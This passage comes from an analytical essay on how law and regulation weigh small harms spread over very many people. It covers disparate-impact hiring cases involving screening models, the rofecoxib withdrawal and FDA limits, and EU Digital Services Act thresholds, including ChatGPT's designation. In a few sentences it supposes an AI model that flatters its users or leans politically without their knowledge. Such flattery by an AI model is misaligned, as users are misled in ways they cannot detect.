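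Driverless cars pose the same problem, but the harm is deaths rather than lost interviews. Suppose human drivers kill 10,000 people a year, and replacing them all with driverless cars today would cut those deaths by 20%. A regulator who waited five years for cars four times as safe as human drivers would allow 10,000 deaths that the earlier cars could have prevented.

A passenger could still have good reason to demand a car that is safer than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If her own risk is half the average, switching to a car that is only 20% safer than average would raise her risk by 60%. She needs a car twice as safe as average to break even, even if she has no prejudice against machines. The same reasoning holds for an applicant who mostly applies to fair employers, except that she can't choose who reads her application. Regulators could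 avoid some of this conflict by encouraging the most dangerous drivers, or the most biased employers, to switch first.

A standard can also start at parity and rise. Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest copying the efficiency rules for refrigerators, which hold new products to a minimum that regulators raise over time. They also propose taxing a model according to how biased it is and how much people use it. In the running example, a $1 million correction would restore 25,000 interviews, so it would cost less than a tax of more than $40 per lost interview. A vendor with a thousandth of the volume would owe about $1,000 at that rate and would probably pay it rather than correct the lean.

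## How discrimination law treats small gaps in large samples

Under American law, an employer can be liable for a hiring gap that nobody intended. Under the theory of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages a protected group. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to include this theory. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither had much to do with performing the jobs well, and the requirement excluded more Black applicants than white ones. Congress added the theory to the statute in 1991.

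Disparate impact theory covers a half-point gap that a screening model produces by accident, provided half a point is large enough. Courts disagree about whether it is, and part of the disagreement is about volume, because a gap that small shows up only in a very large sample.

### Two tests for the same gap

A disparate-impact claim has three steps. The applicants must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact (the prima facie case). The employer can then defend the practice by proving that it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If that defence succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt.

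The employer's defence depends on whether the practice is useful enough to justify, much like the decision to release a model. Searching for an alternative is more like deciding whether to repair the model. An employer could therefore prove that its model is well worth using and still fail to justify leaving the tendency uncorrected.

Courts and agencies have used two tests to judge whether a gap is enough for a prima facie case. One is the four-fifths rule, under which a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal agencies published the rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Raghavan and Kim explain in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the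 agencies meant it as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to investigate. In court, a ratio below four-fifths is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

The other test is for statistical significance, which measures how unlikely an observed difference would be by chance alone. In a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court wrote that a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. For a gap in pass rates, this standard deviation is the standard error. If there were no true gap, a difference of at least two standard errors would occur about one time in twenty.

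The table applies both tests to the running example.

| Applicants per group | Interviews lost | Ratio of pass rates | Below four-fifths? | Gap in standard errors | More than two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.99 | No | 0.2 | No |
| 100,000 | 500 | 0.99 | No | 2.2 | Yes |
| 5 million | 25,000 | 0.99 | No | 15.8 | Yes |

The model's bias is the same in every row, and only the statistical power to detect it changes. An employer would need about 77,000 applicants from each group before a half-point gap typically reached 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold. Higher volume alone never violates the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of the groups' interview rates stays at 0.99. With 5 million applicants per group, group B could get 500,000 fewer interviews than group A before the ratio fell below four-fifths.

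A hiring gap can also fail the four-fifths test without being statistically significant. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, a firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The women's hiring rate is 67% of the men's, well under four-fifths, but the ten-point gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain it.

The standard errors in the table assume that every decision is independent. If each applicant applied ten times and always got the same answer from the model, 5 million applications would carry no more information than 500,000 independent ones. The gap would then be 5 standard errors instead of 15.8, which is still more than enough for statistical significance.

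### One point in Boston, four and a half in Texas

Practical significance concerns whether a difference is large enough to matter, rather than whether it is real. Federal appeals courts are split over whether applicants must show it as well as statistical significance. Ko observed in *Big Enough To Matter* (2016) that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had settled the question.

The First Circuit does not require plaintiffs to show that a statistically significant gap is also large. Judge Kayatta gave the court's reasons in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). The Boston police tested officers' hair for cocaine every year. Ten Black plaintiffs, most of whom had lost their jobs after a positive result, argued that the test gave false positives in types of hair common among Black people.

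From 1999 to 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive (1.3%), compared with 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones (0.3%). The one-point gap amounted to 7.14 standard deviations. The trial court ruled for the department, relying largely on the four-fifths rule. The ratio of pass rates was 0.99, the same as in the running example. The First Circuit reversed this part of the ruling and held that the plaintiffs had made their prima facie case.

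Kayatta conceded that the size of a gap should matter somehow. A very small gap is unlikely to conceal deliberate discrimination, and trying to shrink it may not work. But he knew of no accepted way to measure practical significance, and he thought the four-fifths rule was a poor substitute. Suppose a department with 500 Black and 1,200 white officers fires 90 Black officers and nobody else. It satisfies the rule because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs. If it instead gave raises to 12 white officers and 3 Black officers, it would violate the rule, because 0.6% is less than four-fifths of 1%.

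The result also depends on whether one compares pass rates or failure rates. In Boston, Black officers passed almost as often as white officers but failed about five times as often.

Any threshold for size would also have to account for severity. Kayatta compared this with drug safety, where a slight rise in mild side effects might be tolerable but the same rise in deaths might not. He thought losing a job over alleged drug use affected an officer more in practice than doing worse on one part of a promotion test.

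The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had ruled the other way in *Frazier v. Garrison I.S.D.* (1993), holding that a difference of 4.5 percentage points was trivial when 95% of applicants passed. Tobia points out in *Disparate Statistics* that the court deduced this from an earlier case, in which 7.1 points had not been enough. If 95% of one group and 90.5% of the other had passed, the second group would have failed almost twice as often. Under these precedents, the half-point lean could support a claim in Boston once the sample was large enough, but probably not in Texas at any volume.

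### Boeing's older workers

Commentators disagree about whether the Tenth Circuit's *Apsley v. The Boeing Company* (2012) supports a practical-significance requirement. Tobia, following Ko, lists it among the decisions against one. Maatman and Riley (2014) and Gutman, in *Practical Significance Needed for Large Sample Comparisons*, read it as imposing one.

In 2005 Boeing sold a division in Kansas and Oklahoma and dismissed its workforce of more than 10,000. The buyer, Spirit, hired 8,354 of them the next day. Workers aged 40 or over sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, a separate statute that also allows disparate-impact claims. Their statistician calculated that Spirit would have hired 7,285 older workers under an age-neutral process. It hired 7,237, or 48 fewer. A shortfall that large would occur by chance less than once in 50,000 times.

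The trial judge called the difference practically insignificant and noted that hiring 48 more older people would have removed it. The Tenth Circuit criticised this reasoning. People would suspect a coin that came up heads 510,000 times in a million tosses because the imbalance had persisted over so many tosses, and the court thought the same of a gap across thousands of hiring decisions. It also quoted a textbook's objection that anyone can explain away a statistically significant result by imagining enough events that didn't happen. Taken alone, these passages suggest that the court opposed requiring a gap to be large.

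But that discussion concerned a different claim, that the companies had deliberately discriminated as a regular practice, which the workers also lost. On the disparate impact claim, the Tenth Circuit agreed that the disparity was very unlikely to be due to chance but rejected the claim because the disparity was "in absolute numbers, very small". It cited an earlier decision allowing courts to require that a disparity be "substantial" as well as statistically significant. Maatman and Riley and Gutman are therefore closer to what the court decided, although the court tied its ruling to the circumstances of the case and set no minimum.

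For a high-volume model, a lot depends on whether a court measures the gap by percentage or by number of people. Spirit hired just over 99% as many older workers as the statistician predicted, and the screening model passes 99% as many people in group B as it would at group A's rate. The percentages are nearly the same, but group B's 25,000 lost interviews are about 500 times as many as the 48 lost jobs at Spirit. A court that went by the percentage would reject group B's claim at any volume, while a court that went by the number of people might not.

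### Whether a claim should need a minimum size

Tobia argues that courts use "practical significance" for two different questions: whether the evidence is strong enough to show that a disparity exists (a confidence inquiry), and whether an existing disparity is large enough to matter legally (a magnitude inquiry). He thinks some courts confuse the two, so courts may be less divided than they seem.

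One of his examples is *Waisome v. Port Authority* (1991), in which the Second Circuit discounted a gap of 2.68 standard deviations because it would have been statistically insignificant if two more Black candidates had passed. Counting the extra passes needed to erase significance mostly tests how robust a finding is. With 100,000 applicants per group, 62 more passes for group B would make the half-percentage-point gap insignificant. With 5 million per group, it would take about 21,900, although each applicant's disadvantage is no greater.

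Tobia accepts that courts may ask at every step of a claim how confident they can be that a disparity is real, but he rejects a minimum size for a prima facie case. Title VII refers to a practice that "causes a disparate impact" without specifying how large the impact must be, and in *Griggs* the Supreme Court wanted employers to remove every unnecessary barrier. A minimum would also leave each court to decide which disadvantages deserve its attention. For similar reasons, he would accept an alternative practice that reduced a gap from 20 points to only 15.

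He thinks size does matter in the employer's defence, because a practice that disadvantages a group should be strongly connected to the job. In a 1978 case, a court rejected U.S. Steel's hiring tests partly because their correlation with job performance was only about 0.3, which meant they explained about 9% of the variation in performance. On this approach, a vendor could not defend a biased screening model merely by showing that its scores predict performance slightly better than chance.

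Tobia's argument from the legal texts is not conclusive. He relies on a 2009 Supreme Court opinion that describes a prima facie case as "a significant statistical disparity" and nothing more. But "significant" can mean either unlikely to be due to chance or large, and Ko notes that the Supreme Court has also referred to "substantial" disparities without giving a formula. A better argument is that a prima facie case only requires the employer to justify its practice. Kayatta asks why an employer that cannot do so should keep the practice "merely because the number of people harmed is small."

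Stenger (2015), in *The First Circuit Strikes Out in Jones v. City of Boston*, argues for a minimum disparity size. In a passage that Tobia quotes, he reasons that statistical significance shows that a disparity exists, while practical significance shows whether it is large enough to have a real-world impact.

Without a minimum gap size, large vendors would almost always have to justify themselves. With 5 million applicants per group, a gap of about 0.06 percentage points is statistically significant. Groups often differ in experience or schooling, and a significance test rules out only chance, so even an accurate model would probably show a significant gap between some groups. The vendor would have to defend that model, while a vendor with a more biased model and fewer customers might not. Jacobs, Murphy and Silva made this complaint in the subtitle of a 2013 article, *Being Big Is Worse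 than Being Bad*, which Tobia cites.

Kayatta thought other requirements provided most of the protection that a minimum gap size would. Small gaps rarely reach statistical significance because large samples are often unavailable. Applicants who do rely on a large sample must show with equal confidence that their proposed alternative would have a smaller impact.

A shared screening model weakens both protections, because its vendor has a very large sample and can test a correction on it. Suppose a correction reduces the gap from half a percentage point to a quarter, and testers run the original and corrected models on separate sets of applicants. With 100,000 applicants per group in each set, the improvement is 0.8 standard errors, too small for anyone to be confident of it. With 5 million per group, it is 5.6 standard errors. High volume therefore makes it easier to prove both that the gap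 exists and that a correction works.

In the Boston case, the First Circuit ruled in 2016 that the hair test was job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to NT Lakis' *Hair Testing Ruling by First Circuit Illustrates Challenge of Defending Selection Practice*. The court left a jury to decide whether the department should have used follow-up random urine tests to detect false positives.

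### Agency policy and the statute since 2025

Federal policy has turned against disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew parts of its regulations under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money, because it reads that law as prohibiting only intentional discrimination. On 9 June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel addressed employment in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion written to the EEOC's chair.

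The Office of Legal Counsel considers the 1978 Guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions based on race. It reads Title VII as prohibiting only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under this reading, an employer could defend any practice that is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would produce a smaller one.

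On that reading, a half-point lean that a model learned by accident would rarely lead to liability, however many people it affected. The groups in the running example are equally qualified, so a corrected model would serve employers at least as well and would probably count as an equally effective alternative. An employer that knew this and still refused the corrected model might find it harder to deny that it intended to discriminate.

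The opinion guides federal agencies, but courts don't have to adopt it. The statute still contains all three steps of a disparate-impact claim. In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court held that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices, "not simply the motivation". Only Congress can repeal the statute, though the Supreme Court could narrow it or strike it down.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its interpretation of the Guidelines, which includes the four-fifths rule. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency projected in July that it would issue the final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, but agencies often miss such dates. Employers would lose an officially accepted method of proving that a test is job-related. Private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring claims.

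The EEOC has separately proposed ending the Guidelines' requirement to keep records that allow analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. For mild tendencies, this could matter more than losing the four-fifths rule, which rarely catches them. Detecting a half-point gap requires records of tens of thousands of applicants from each group, while a few hundred files may be enough to reveal a large bias.

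Some states and cities are moving in the opposite direction. National Law Review reports that a growing number require bias audits of automated hiring tools or enforce their own disparate-impact standards. An employer that recruits nationally may therefore have to follow the strictest of these rules, whatever the EEOC does.

Private plaintiffs can also sue the vendor. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him pursue disparate-impact claims on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

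The half-point gap would seldom show up in one small employer's records, but suing the vendor makes it possible to pool the records of many. Similarly, at Boeing, the statistician found significant differences in hiring in only three of the nineteen management groups he could analyse, although the overall result was very unlikely to be chance. The Tenth Circuit noted a critic's calculation that most groups would have shown no significant difference even if only workers under 40 had been hired.

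Workday said in court filings that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. If two groups each submitted a billion independent applications and about 50% passed, a gap of 0.005 percentage points between their pass rates would be statistically significant. A court that required a minimum gap would probably dismiss the claim, because the difference would change only one decision in 20,000, even though the group with the lower pass rate would lose 50,000 interviews.

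## How a small added risk was weighed in the rofecoxib withdrawal

Drug regulators also have to judge small effects that show up only in large samples. Rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, raised the risk of heart attacks, strokes and other clots by less than one percentage point a year in the trial that led Merck to withdraw it. An estimated 80 million people had taken it (Walling, 2005, *Degree of Cardiovascular Risk from Use of Rofecoxib*). The records show how much the people deciding whether it should stay on sale considered the number of patients exposed, and how much they weighed each patient's benefit against the risk.

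### Approval and the VIGOR trial

Older anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain, while blocking COX-1 can lead to stomach ulcers and bleeding. Merck developed rofecoxib to block only COX-2. Before the drug went on sale, researchers had suggested that blocking only COX-2 might upset the balance between a substance that discourages clotting and one that promotes it.

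The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib in May 1999. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005) reports that in eight trials with about 5,400 patients, those on rofecoxib had 0.92 times as many serious clotting events as those on older drugs. The 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 1.67, so the trials could not rule out an increase of two-thirds. Karha and Topol (2004) point out in *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* that the trials lasted only three to six months and involved patients at low risk of heart disease.

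Merck ran the next large trial, VIGOR, to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach. It gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either naproxen or 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and followed them for a median of nine months. Rofecoxib did protect the stomach. Perforations, obstructions and major bleeds occurred 5.9 times per 1,000 patient-years on rofecoxib, compared with 13.7 on naproxen. (A thousand patient-years could be 1,000 people taking a drug for a year or 2,000 taking it for six months.) But 45 of the 4,047 patients on rofecoxib had a clotting event, compared with 19 of the 4,029 on naproxen.

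That comes to about nine extra clotting events and eight fewer serious stomach complications per 1,000 patient-years. By the formula N(b − h), treating more patients would not change whether the benefit or the harm was larger. The choice between the drugs depended on how bad a heart attack is compared with a bleeding ulcer, and on whether rofecoxib caused the nine extra events.

The published article made the heart risk easy to miss. Berman (2021) notes in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* that the article gave the stomach results as the risk on rofecoxib relative to naproxen but reversed the comparison for heart attacks. It reported that naproxen patients' heart attack risk was 0.2 times that of rofecoxib patients, so readers had to work out that rofecoxib patients had about five times as many heart attacks.

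### Whether naproxen protected the heart

VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. In a laboratory comparison, naproxen stopped blood platelets from clumping about as well as aspirin, while rofecoxib had hardly any effect on them. Merck also had trials comparing rofecoxib with a placebo in people who had, or were at risk of, Alzheimer's disease. The relative risk of a clotting event in those trials was 0.85 in September 2000 and 1.01 (interval 0.67 to 1.53) in the final data.

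Shari Targum, an FDA reviewer whom Berman quotes, objected that no placebo-controlled trial had shown that naproxen protects the heart. To explain the whole difference in VIGOR, naproxen would have had to prevent 58% of clotting events, which Merck acknowledged would be a large effect. The Alzheimer's trials were only partly reassuring, because 36 people died while taking rofecoxib and 19 while taking the placebo. Merck saw no pattern in the causes of death that pointed to the drug.

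Jüni and colleagues later combined 18 trials and found no significant protection from naproxen, according to Walling. The relative risk of a heart attack with rofecoxib was 2.93 compared with naproxen and 1.04 compared with placebo. These point estimates fit Merck's explanation, but the confidence interval for the placebo comparison ran from 0.34 to 3.12, which is compatible with a tripling of the risk.

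In April 2002 the FDA had Merck add precautions about heart risk to the package insert. Karha and Topol thought this was far too little, and criticised Merck for not running a trial in patients who already had heart disease. Merck planned instead to pool the heart data from three placebo-controlled trials it was running for other purposes, with more than 25,000 patients in total. The first of these was APPROVe.

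### The APPROVe trial

The APPROVe trial tested whether 25 mg of rofecoxib a day would prevent new colon polyps in people who had already had some removed. Polyps returned in 41% of patients on the drug, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. But in September 2004, the trial's external safety board recommended stopping treatment because of clotting events. Merck learned of the recommendation on 23 September and withdrew the drug worldwide a week later.

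| | VIGOR | APPROVe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | 2,586 with past colon polyps |
| Daily dose of rofecoxib | 50 mg | 25 mg |
| Comparison | Naproxen | Placebo |
| Patients with a clotting event, rofecoxib and comparison | 45 and 19 | 45 and 25 |
| As a share of each group | 1.1% and 0.5% | 3.5% and 1.9% |
| Difference | 0.6 percentage points | 1.6 percentage points |
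| Patient-years | 2,807 and 2,809 | 3,041 and 3,315 |
| Events per 1,000 patient-years | 16.0 and 6.8 | 14.8 and 7.5 |
| Excess per 1,000 patient-years | About 9 | About 7 |

The difference in APPROVe is more than twice as large as the one in VIGOR only because APPROVe followed people for longer. The excess in APPROVe was 7.3 events per 1,000 patient-years, or one extra event for about every 140 people who took the drug for a year. The 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 2 to 12.5, because the trial recorded only 70 events.

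Merck reported that the two groups in APPROVe began to differ only after 18 months of treatment. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed most patients for at least a year after treatment stopped and counted heart attacks, strokes and certain deaths. It found 59 in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, and the relative risk did not change substantially over time. It concluded that the data were compatible with a risk that begins early.

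The total number of extra events depends on how many people took rofecoxib, how long each person took it, and when the added risk began. If the risk applied from the first day and 80 million people each took the drug for one month, about 48,000 of them would have had an extra event. If each took it for a year, about 580,000 would have. If the risk began only after 18 months, there would have been no extra events in either case.

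### From two trials to 140,000 cases

In January 2005, a study led by David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, estimated that rofecoxib could have caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States (Mayor, 2005, *Rofecoxib caused excess heart disease*). Up to 40% of those cases may have been fatal (HealthDay, 2005, *Study blames Vioxx for up to 140,000 cases of heart disease*).

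Most of the study concerned 1.4 million members of a Californian health plan who had taken anti-inflammatory drugs. The researchers compared 8,143 people who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease with 31,496 similar people who had not. People taking rofecoxib had 1.34 times the risk of those who had stopped taking any such drug more than two months earlier, with a confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.82. At doses above 25 mg the ratio was 3.00, but this was based on only ten cases.

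The national estimate did not use these ratios. Graham and his co-authors took relative risks from the randomised trials instead, about 2 for standard doses and 5 for high ones. Americans had filled about 107 million prescriptions for rofecoxib, some 18% of them for high doses. For the number of heart attacks to expect without the drug, the authors used rates from other studies of anti-inflammatory drugs, which ranged from 7.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 patient-years. For each dose, the calculation is

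extra cases = patient-years × rate without the drug × (relative risk − 1)

These inputs reproduce the published range if an average prescription lasted about 25 days, which gives 7.3 million patient-years. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Extra cases |
|---|---|
| As published | 88,000 to 140,000 |
| High doses only double the risk, as standard doses do | 58,000 to 91,000 |
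| Relative risks from the Californian patients (1.23 and 3.00) | 31,000 to 49,000 |
| 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years without the drug | 16,000 |

The second row shows how much depends on the dispute over naproxen, because the fivefold risk at high doses came from VIGOR. The last row uses the median rate in the comparison groups of the trials that Jüni and colleagues combined, a rate that is probably too low for ordinary patients. *The trade-off between cardiovascular and gastrointestinal effects of rofecoxib* (2005) reports that Dutch doctors tended to prescribe the drug to people with a lot of existing heart disease, because such patients also seemed to need protection from stomach bleeding.

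Critics mostly attacked the Californian data. Merck argued in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* that studies without random assignment are prone to bias, especially when insurers steer patients at higher risk towards a particular drug. The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study* reports that Graham's team also acknowledged having too few cases to say whether the risk varied with length of use. The national total multiplies every month of use by the same risk, so its accuracy depends on whether the risk varied. An earlier FDA document had linked the drug to 27,785 heart attacks and deaths, according to a headline that Berman cites.

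The share of cases that were fatal is also uncertain. In the Californian data, 27% of the serious cases were fatal. Applying that share to the published range of serious cases gives 24,000 to 38,000 deaths, while a 40% share gives 35,000 to 56,000. The estimate also leaves out the stomach bleeds that rofecoxib prevented, so it measures the drug's harm rather than its net effect. Even the lowest estimate in the table represents thousands of people with a serious illness that another treatment might have prevented.

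### What Merck and the FDA weighed

Merck said it withdrew rofecoxib because the APPROVe data raised questions and because other treatments were available for which no placebo-controlled trial suggested a heart risk. It believed it could have kept selling the drug with a new label. Merck did not list the number of people taking rofecoxib among its reasons. It did cite large numbers in the drug's favor, writing that Americans filled more than 70 million prescriptions a year for anti-inflammatory drugs, so the stomach damage those drugs caused was a problem with "significant public health implications".

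The second reason was weaker than it sounds. The alternatives looked safer partly because hardly anyone had run long placebo-controlled trials of them.

The FDA convened two advisory committees in February 2005 to discuss what its letter to manufacturers called "overall benefit to risk considerations". The members voted on whether the benefits and risks of each of three COX-2 drugs supported keeping it on the market. They voted 31 to 1 in favor of celecoxib (Celebrex), 17 to 13 with two abstentions in favor of valdecoxib (Bextra), and 17 to 15 in favor of rofecoxib. A New York Times headline that Prescrire cites reported that ten of the panellists who backed the drugs had ties to industry. Those votes could have decided the results for valdecoxib and rofecoxib, which had margins of four and two.

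Two senior FDA officials then set out the agency's reasoning in a memo, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and cardiovascular risk*. They saw an urgent need to act, without waiting years for better data, because the harms were serious and "a very large number of patients" used these drugs. But they decided what to do about each drug by comparing its risks with its benefits for the patients who took it.

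Celecoxib stayed on sale with a strong warning, although one trial had found 2.5 times the risk seen with a placebo at 400 mg a day and 3.4 times at 800 mg. A nearly identical trial had found almost no increase. Valdecoxib had to be withdrawn, although the committees had narrowly voted in its favour. It had no demonstrated advantage over similar drugs, and it seemed to cause more cases of a rare and dangerous skin reaction. The FDA had received seven reports of deaths from that reaction. Ketorolac, an older drug with serious risks, stayed because it was the only one of the group that doctors could inject for pain.

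Jenkins and Seligman asked only for clearer labels on the drugs that people buy without a prescription, such as ibuprofen, because they expected any heart risk from low doses over a few days to be minimal. If the FDA had set its limits by the number of users, it would have been strictest with these drugs. For all the prescription drugs in the class, Jenkins and Seligman recommended a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about heart attacks and strokes. They reasoned that the evidence did not clearly separate COX-2 drugs from the older ones, so a patient who switched might not reduce her risk.

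Critics were the main ones to argue from the number of patients exposed. Eric Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* that with tens of millions of patients, "even a fraction of a percent excess" in serious events would affect thousands of people. Karha and Topol blamed the FDA's delay for tens of thousands of heart attacks and strokes. These are good reasons to have investigated sooner, since finding out whether a drug is harmful matters more when more people take it. But they do not show that a risk worth taking for one patient stops being worth it when millions of others take it too.

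This kind of harm is also hard to see, even at high volume. Jenkins and Seligman noted that doctors' voluntary reports cannot reveal a small increase in something as common as a heart attack. Seven deaths from a rare skin reaction attracted attention because each was unusual, while thousands of extra heart attacks could be mistaken for ordinary ones. The screening model's 25,000 lost interviews are similarly hard to distinguish from 2.5 million other rejections.

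### A numerical limit for diabetes drugs

The FDA later set an explicit limit on heart risk for diabetes drugs. Companies had been winning approval for these drugs by showing that they lowered blood sugar, which does not establish that they are safe for the heart. In 2007 an analysis of trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone found 43% more heart attacks among patients who took it. People with diabetes already have a high risk of heart disease, so even a modest relative increase could do them considerable harm.

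FDA guidance issued in December 2008 required a company to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events on its drug with the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company generally had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

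The two limits resemble a loose release tolerance followed by a stricter one, but they mostly concern how much evidence the company has. Suppose a drug has no effect on the heart. To have a 90% chance of meeting a limit L, a trial with two equal groups needs about

4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ (ln L)²

events. That is about 122 events for a limit of 1.8 and 611 for 1.3. By allowing the looser limit first, the FDA let patients have a promising drug while the company collected the other 489 events.

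Rofecoxib's approval trials had an upper limit of 1.67. Under a rule like this, the FDA could still have approved the drug in 1999 but would have required a dedicated trial of heart risk straight away. The comparison is rough, because the approval trials mostly used other painkillers as the control and no independent panel had checked the events.

Neither limit depended on how many people would take the drug. A ratio of 1.3 was acceptable for a drug with ten thousand users and for one with ten million, although the second could cause a thousand times as many heart attacks. By 2020 the trials that followed the guidance had not found an increase in heart attacks or strokes, and several had found a decrease. The FDA withdrew the guidance that March. In its draft replacement, the agency dropped both limits and asked for broader safety data before approval, including at least 4,000 patient-years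 on the new drug and enough patients who were older or had heart or kidney disease.

### Where a model differs from a drug

A patient who stopped taking rofecoxib could start another painkiller the same day, and her doctor knew roughly what it would do. An employer that withdraws a screening model may have no comparable substitute. It would probably return to recruiters, who could look less biased than the model because nobody has measured their bias, just as older painkillers looked safer than rofecoxib because their risks had been studied less thoroughly.

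The patient also receives both the pain relief and the risk. If she is clearly warned, she can decide whether the relief is worth the risk, take the lowest dose that works, or stop. An applicant from group B can do none of this because the employer chooses the model, and the employer also keeps the savings. The user of a flattering assistant is closer to the patient, but nobody in a doctor's role reviews her case, and she has no way of knowing how much the assistant is flattering her.

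Drug companies must also run controlled trials before they sell a drug, and in those trials they can count heart attacks directly. The developer of a screening model can run an equally direct test with paired résumés at far lower cost. A trial of flattery or political slant that ran as long as APPROVe might outlast several versions of the model.

Merck could not remove the heart risk from rofecoxib and keep the drug's other effects. It could only warn patients or stop selling the drug, so the case is mostly about how much risk is acceptable in a released product. A developer can often retrain a model and keep it on the market, so the rofecoxib decisions offer little guidance on how large a tendency a developer may leave uncorrected.

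## Laws that ask more of larger services and developers

Several laws on online services and AI take size into account, unlike the FDA's heart-risk limits for diabetes drugs, which did not depend on the number of users. A company that passes a certain number of users, amount of computing power or level of revenue takes on duties that its smaller competitors don't have. Most of these duties require the company to look for harm and report on it, but don't lower the amount of harm it may cause. The rules for very large banks come closer to a tolerance that shrinks with size.

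### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on illegal and harmful content online. All online platforms and search engines have some duties under it, and the strictest apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, legislators set stricter duties for these services because they may cause risks to society "different in scope and impact from those caused by smaller platforms". That wording covers both more of the same harm and new kinds of harm, which McKenna and Hartzog would distinguish.

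The European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates the services that reach the threshold. The EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025) lists the providers' obligations. They must assess the risks their service poses to society, change its design where necessary, pay for an independent audit and give researchers access to data. They must also offer recommendations that don't rely on profiling users, keep a public archive of advertisements, set up a compliance department, publish transparency reports and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. Fines can reach 6% of a company's global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal.

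The risk assessment uses much the same quantities as the formula H = N × p × s. Providers should consider the probability and severity of a harm, and the legislators suggest also asking whether it could affect many people and how hard it would be to undo. A provider that follows this advice could not dismiss a mild tendency merely because each user hardly notices it.

Broughton Micova examined the reasoning in *What is the harm in size?* (2021), while the DSA was still a draft. She argued that large platforms can damage public institutions such as elections, and that minor harms can accumulate until they degrade the social environment. One of her examples, from the philosopher Andrew Kernohan, is of many drivers who each do little damage but together cause very harmful pollution. Facebook and Snap were among the supporters of the project behind her paper, although her recommendations would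 have put more platforms under the strictest rules.

However, each person counts once a month toward the threshold, whether she asks one question or a thousand. Suppose one assistant has 50 million monthly users in the EU who each ask one question, and another has 40 million who each ask a hundred. The second gives 80 times as many answers, but only the first reaches the threshold. If the effects of flattery build up with repetition, the assistant below the threshold could be the more harmful one.

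### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first chatbot to receive this status. OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU for the six months to March 2026, more than three times the threshold. The Commission's announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, but PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of December 2026.

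The duties will take effect long after ChatGPT's search function passed the user threshold. *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, from The Decoder, puts the figure at 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, just under the threshold. On 22 October 2025, OpenAI reported 120.4 million. The Commission designated the service ten months after that report, and OpenAI will not have to comply until more than fourteen months after it. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives the latest count, 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026.

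Most of the delay came from uncertainty about what kind of service ChatGPT was, rather than from counting its users. The Commission designated Shein, an online marketplace, two months after Shein reported 108 million users. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* called ChatGPT's designation hypothetical in October 2025 because the tool didn't fit the existing category. The Commission eventually decided that ChatGPT is a hybrid service and counts as a search engine because it can search the web in response to a question.

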